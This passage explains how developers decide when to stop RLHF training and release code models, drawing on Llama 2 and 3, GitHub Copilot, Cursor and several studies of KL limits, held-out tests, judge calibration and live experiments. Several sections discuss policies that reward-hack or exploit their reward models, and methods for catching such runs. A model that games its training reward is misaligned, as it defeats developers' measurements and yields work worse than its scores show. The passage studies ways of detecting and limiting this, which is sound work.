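A KL limit is the easiest stopping rule to apply because training software can compute the divergence at every step. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), however, found that with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred answers from a run stopped when a detector signalled reward hacking over answers from a run with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty also restricting useful changes.

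A KL limit does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose the reference model ends its function with A's unsorted set half the time, and training raises that to every time. This change adds $\log 2$, or about 0.7, to the KL divergence, far below a budget of 7.4. A harmless change, such as writing longer comments, could use up much of the budget.

Held-out tests, such as unit tests on problems that the policy never trains on, measure code quality more directly. *EvalStop* (2026) compared ways of deciding which training runs to stop. Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but ended 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and ended 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at similar points in both groups. Using a separate evaluation signal ended only 1.5% of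 the healthy runs, and 98.3% of the runs it stopped had reward hacking.

The score used to decide when to stop has to be separate from the training reward, and using new prompts is not enough to separate them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the predecessor of Llama 3, describes 200 to 400 PPO iterations per model, with early stopping based on held-out prompts. If the same reward model scores those prompts, a policy that has learned to exploit it will probably score well on them too. As a safeguard, Meta also used a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data. Diverging scores from the two models would have been a warning, but Meta saw no divergence. The two models could still share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

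New human comparisons can reveal problems that tests don't cover, such as code that has become tiresome to read. But they are slow, and people miss hidden faults. It makes sense to run tests throughout training and have people compare outputs from only a few promising checkpoints (saved versions of the policy).

### Copilot's nineteen cases

Microsoft worked in roughly this way on the Copilot suggestion model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a test set of 19 editing situations, drawn from failures the team noticed in internal testing. For each one, an LLM judge compares the model's response with a desired and an undesired answer and marks it pass or fail. Microsoft ran this test on a checkpoint every 100 steps. When a checkpoint scored well, the team tested nearby checkpoints at shorter intervals. For example, after a good result at step 400, it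 might test every tenth step from 350 to 450.

The two models that Microsoft released came from steps 690 and 590 of their training runs. Testing only at multiples of 100 steps would have missed both checkpoints, which passed 19 and 18 cases, the highest scores in their runs. Other checkpoints passed as few as 14.

Differences of one or two cases mean little on their own. If a checkpoint has a 90% chance of passing each case independently, it passes all 19 about 14% of the time, and ten equally good checkpoints have a 77% chance of producing at least one perfect score. Microsoft acknowledges that the scores of its chosen checkpoints are not independent evidence of quality. It used the 19 cases to reject bad checkpoints, ran four larger benchmarks, and then had team members and other evaluators try the remaining checkpoints.

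Microsoft could not have based this choice on the training reward. The reward fell from 0.822 at the end of the previous stage to 0.655 at the end of the last one because Microsoft had changed the tasks and added a judge for incomplete suggestions. Microsoft publishes the schedule of 100 steps and the pass counts, but no minimum score for moving to the next stage.

### Stale labels

A run can also end because its reward model no longer fits the policy. At a KL divergence of 7.4, a typical output is about $e^{7.4}$, or roughly 1,600, times as likely under the new policy as under the reference model. Labellers who judged the reference model's programs will have seen few like it. Their labels may cover many examples of unsorted sets, a fault the policy has stopped producing, but none of the faults that have replaced it.

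For Llama 2, Meta collected over 1.4 million preference comparisons in weekly batches. A reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs unlike its training data, so Meta gathered labels on answers from the latest models before each new round of tuning. It trained five successive versions this way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports six rounds, with new preference labels and fine-tuning data in each.

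Neither report's description of its feedback rounds explains why there were that many. Llama 2's reward models were still becoming more accurate as labels accumulated, and Meta saw room for improvement with more annotation. Budgets and release dates are plausible reasons for stopping, but neither report confirms them.

Old preference labels remain partly useful in later rounds. Llama 3's developers used only the latest comparisons for DPO, but they trained each new reward model on all the preference data collected by then, probably because a reward model benefits from examples of many kinds of mistakes.

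New rounds can also undo earlier progress. The third version of Llama 2's chat model, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta fixed this by including the best samples from all earlier versions. A code model could get worse at a rarely used programming language in the same way, and a test set of mostly Python would not reveal it.

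### How many rounds are worthwhile

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to repeated rounds. If $k$ rounds share a total distance $d$ equally, and each has a fresh reward model with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the final gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the worked example, splitting the distance of 2.72 into two rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.30. The formula also implies that if every round continues to its own peak, each adds another 1.36, however many rounds there are. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

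*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of feedback in simulation, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to supply the labels and a 410-million-parameter policy. For most methods, gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the safest choice, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. The models were small and answered general instructions, so gains may not shrink at the same point for a large code model.

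Developers can measure how much the last round of feedback improved the model while they collect labels for the next one. Meta had both the new and the previous version of Llama 2 write answers for the next batch of labels, so the annotators' choices also showed whether the new version was better. Meta used these comparisons to check for regressions, but developers could also use them to decide when to stop, since a win rate of only 51% for the new version would mean that the last round achieved little.

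### Copilot's calibration loop

Microsoft also needed a rule for ending revisions to the LLM judge that supplied Copilot's reward. The team had records of earlier suggestions and how users had responded. In each round, the judge graded every recorded example. The team then calculated two rates, where a positive is a suggestion that the records mark as good:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

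$TP$ and $FN$ are the good suggestions that the judge passed and failed, and $FP$ and $TN$ are the bad suggestions that it passed and failed. A coding agent examined a random sample of each group, looked for patterns in the mistakes and rewrote the judge's instructions. The loop ended after 24 rounds, when neither rate had changed by more than a set threshold since the previous round. False negatives fell by 8.4% and false positives by 1.1%. Microsoft does not give the threshold or the final rates.

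This rule is fully numerical, but it detects only that the judge has stopped changing. Suppose a judge passes 60% of the good suggestions and 40% of the bad ones, and the agent finds no way to improve the judge's instructions. Both rates stay the same and the loop ends with a judge only slightly better than a coin toss. Changes that cancel out can also leave both rates the same, for instance if the judge becomes stricter about Java and more lenient about Python.

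After 24 rounds on the same records, the judge's instructions may also be overfitted to those examples, with exceptions that do not apply elsewhere. Microsoft later used the same examples in its reported offline evaluations, and it cautions that those results may not be independent of the judge's development. Testing the judge on users and dates kept out of all 24 rounds would give a fairer measure.

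Good results on new records would show only that the judge predicts users' reactions, and users sometimes accept faulty code. To check whether the judge recognises good code, developers would need examples that someone had tested or reviewed carefully, including recent responses from the policy it is used to train.

### Checks before release

Cursor has little time for such checks because it can release a new version of Composer every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor runs each version through a series of evaluations, including CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. They do not publish a threshold for "significant". The rounds of feedback have no planned end, so this release check is Cursor's main opportunity to reject an update.

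Frequent small releases can hide a slow decline. If each version made 0.5% fewer useful edits than the one before, a comparison with its predecessor would probably miss the change. After 24 versions, or about five days at that pace, the loss would be 11%. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would reveal the decline, and could detect drift like the fall in Composer's editing rate.

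Release checks of this kind also assume that offline scores are related to users' experience. Microsoft examined this assumption using the 20 Copilot candidates that completed a live experiment, comparing their benchmark scores with the change in users' behaviour separately for each of the project's two phases. In the table, 1 means that two measures rank the candidates identically, −1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

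| Offline score | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Multi-line code completion, graded by tests | Characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Judge's ratio of acceptances to rejections | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Judge's ratio of acceptances to rejections | Characters retained after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
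| The 19 known-failure cases | Characters retained after 5 minutes | – | 0.06 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant after Microsoft corrected for the number of comparisons. Candidates with a better ratio from the judge had fewer dismissals in both phases, which is the most encouraging result. Candidates that did well in simulated sessions tended to have more dismissals, perhaps because that benchmark partly measures how often a model makes suggestions. Passing more unit tests was only weakly correlated with how much code people kept.

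The benchmarks may be more useful than the table suggests. Each phase had at most ten experiments, and with only ten, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Microsoft had also rejected the weakest checkpoints before any user saw them, so the remaining candidates had similar scores. Benchmarks that fail to rank these candidates may still reliably identify terrible models.

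### Guardrails and judgement

For the live experiments, Microsoft chose its target measures in advance and treated others, such as dismissals and retained characters, as guardrails. A candidate had to achieve its intended improvement without making any guardrail measure worse by a statistically significant amount. Several candidates in the second phase failed because users kept significantly less of the code they generated.

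A lack of significance is weak protection, though, because the experiment may have been too small. When Microsoft tested the winner of the first phase, dismissals rose by 16.0%, with a margin of error of 19.1 points. That result passes the guardrail, yet it is compatible with a rise of 35%. A stricter rule would require the upper end of the range to stay below some tolerable loss, such as 5%, so that a small experiment would make release harder instead of easier.

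Microsoft says it also delays a release when the uncertainty is too wide or when testers find serious problems, and these decisions rest on judgement. In one round, two candidates met all the quantitative criteria, but testers found misplaced insertions, duplicated code and too many suggestions. Every checkpoint that Microsoft evaluated for the final model failed the same one of the 19 cases, which involved duplicated code, but the team judged that the effect on users was limited and released the model.

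Microsoft stopped the experiments on four candidates early, in most cases because interim results showed clear regressions. Stopping early protects users, but checking results repeatedly produces more false alarms. If a team checks an experiment at five evenly spaced times and stops as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05, a change with no effect has about a 14% chance of triggering a stop, not 5%. Statisticians use stricter thresholds for interim checks to limit these false alarms, but Microsoft does not say whether it used any.

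### The best of 24 candidates

The live results of the winning Copilot models probably overstate their gains, because the winner among 24 candidates (a separate count from the 24 calibration rounds) probably owes part of its measured gain to chance.

If none of the 24 candidates has any real effect and each measurement has a standard error of $s$, the average result is expected to be zero, but the best is expected to be about $1.95s$ above zero. For accepted suggestions in the final experiment, $s$ was about 3.8 percentage points, so the best of 24 useless candidates would appear to raise acceptances by around 7.4%.

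Microsoft's actual selection was less extreme. It chose one model from 14 candidates in the first phase and one from 10 in the second, and it considered many measures instead of picking the model with the highest score on a single measure. Luck is expected to raise the highest of ten scores by $1.54s$, or about 5.8%.

If candidates really do differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck. When true effects have an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and both effects and errors follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true effect is

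$$\text{measured effect} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

If $\tau$ and $s$ are equal, half of a measured gain of 7.4% is real. Gao and colleagues apply the same formula to reward models, where picking high-scoring answers also picks answers that the model overrates by chance. These random errors make the true gain smaller than the measured one but do not reverse it, so the candidate with the best result is still the best choice if all the measurements are equally precise. The fall in the overoptimisation curve must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues believe the main one is that the policy produces outputs unlike any the reward model was trained on.

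The effects Microsoft reports for its released models come from the same experiments it used to select them. A second experiment on new users, run after the selection, would remove the resulting exaggeration.
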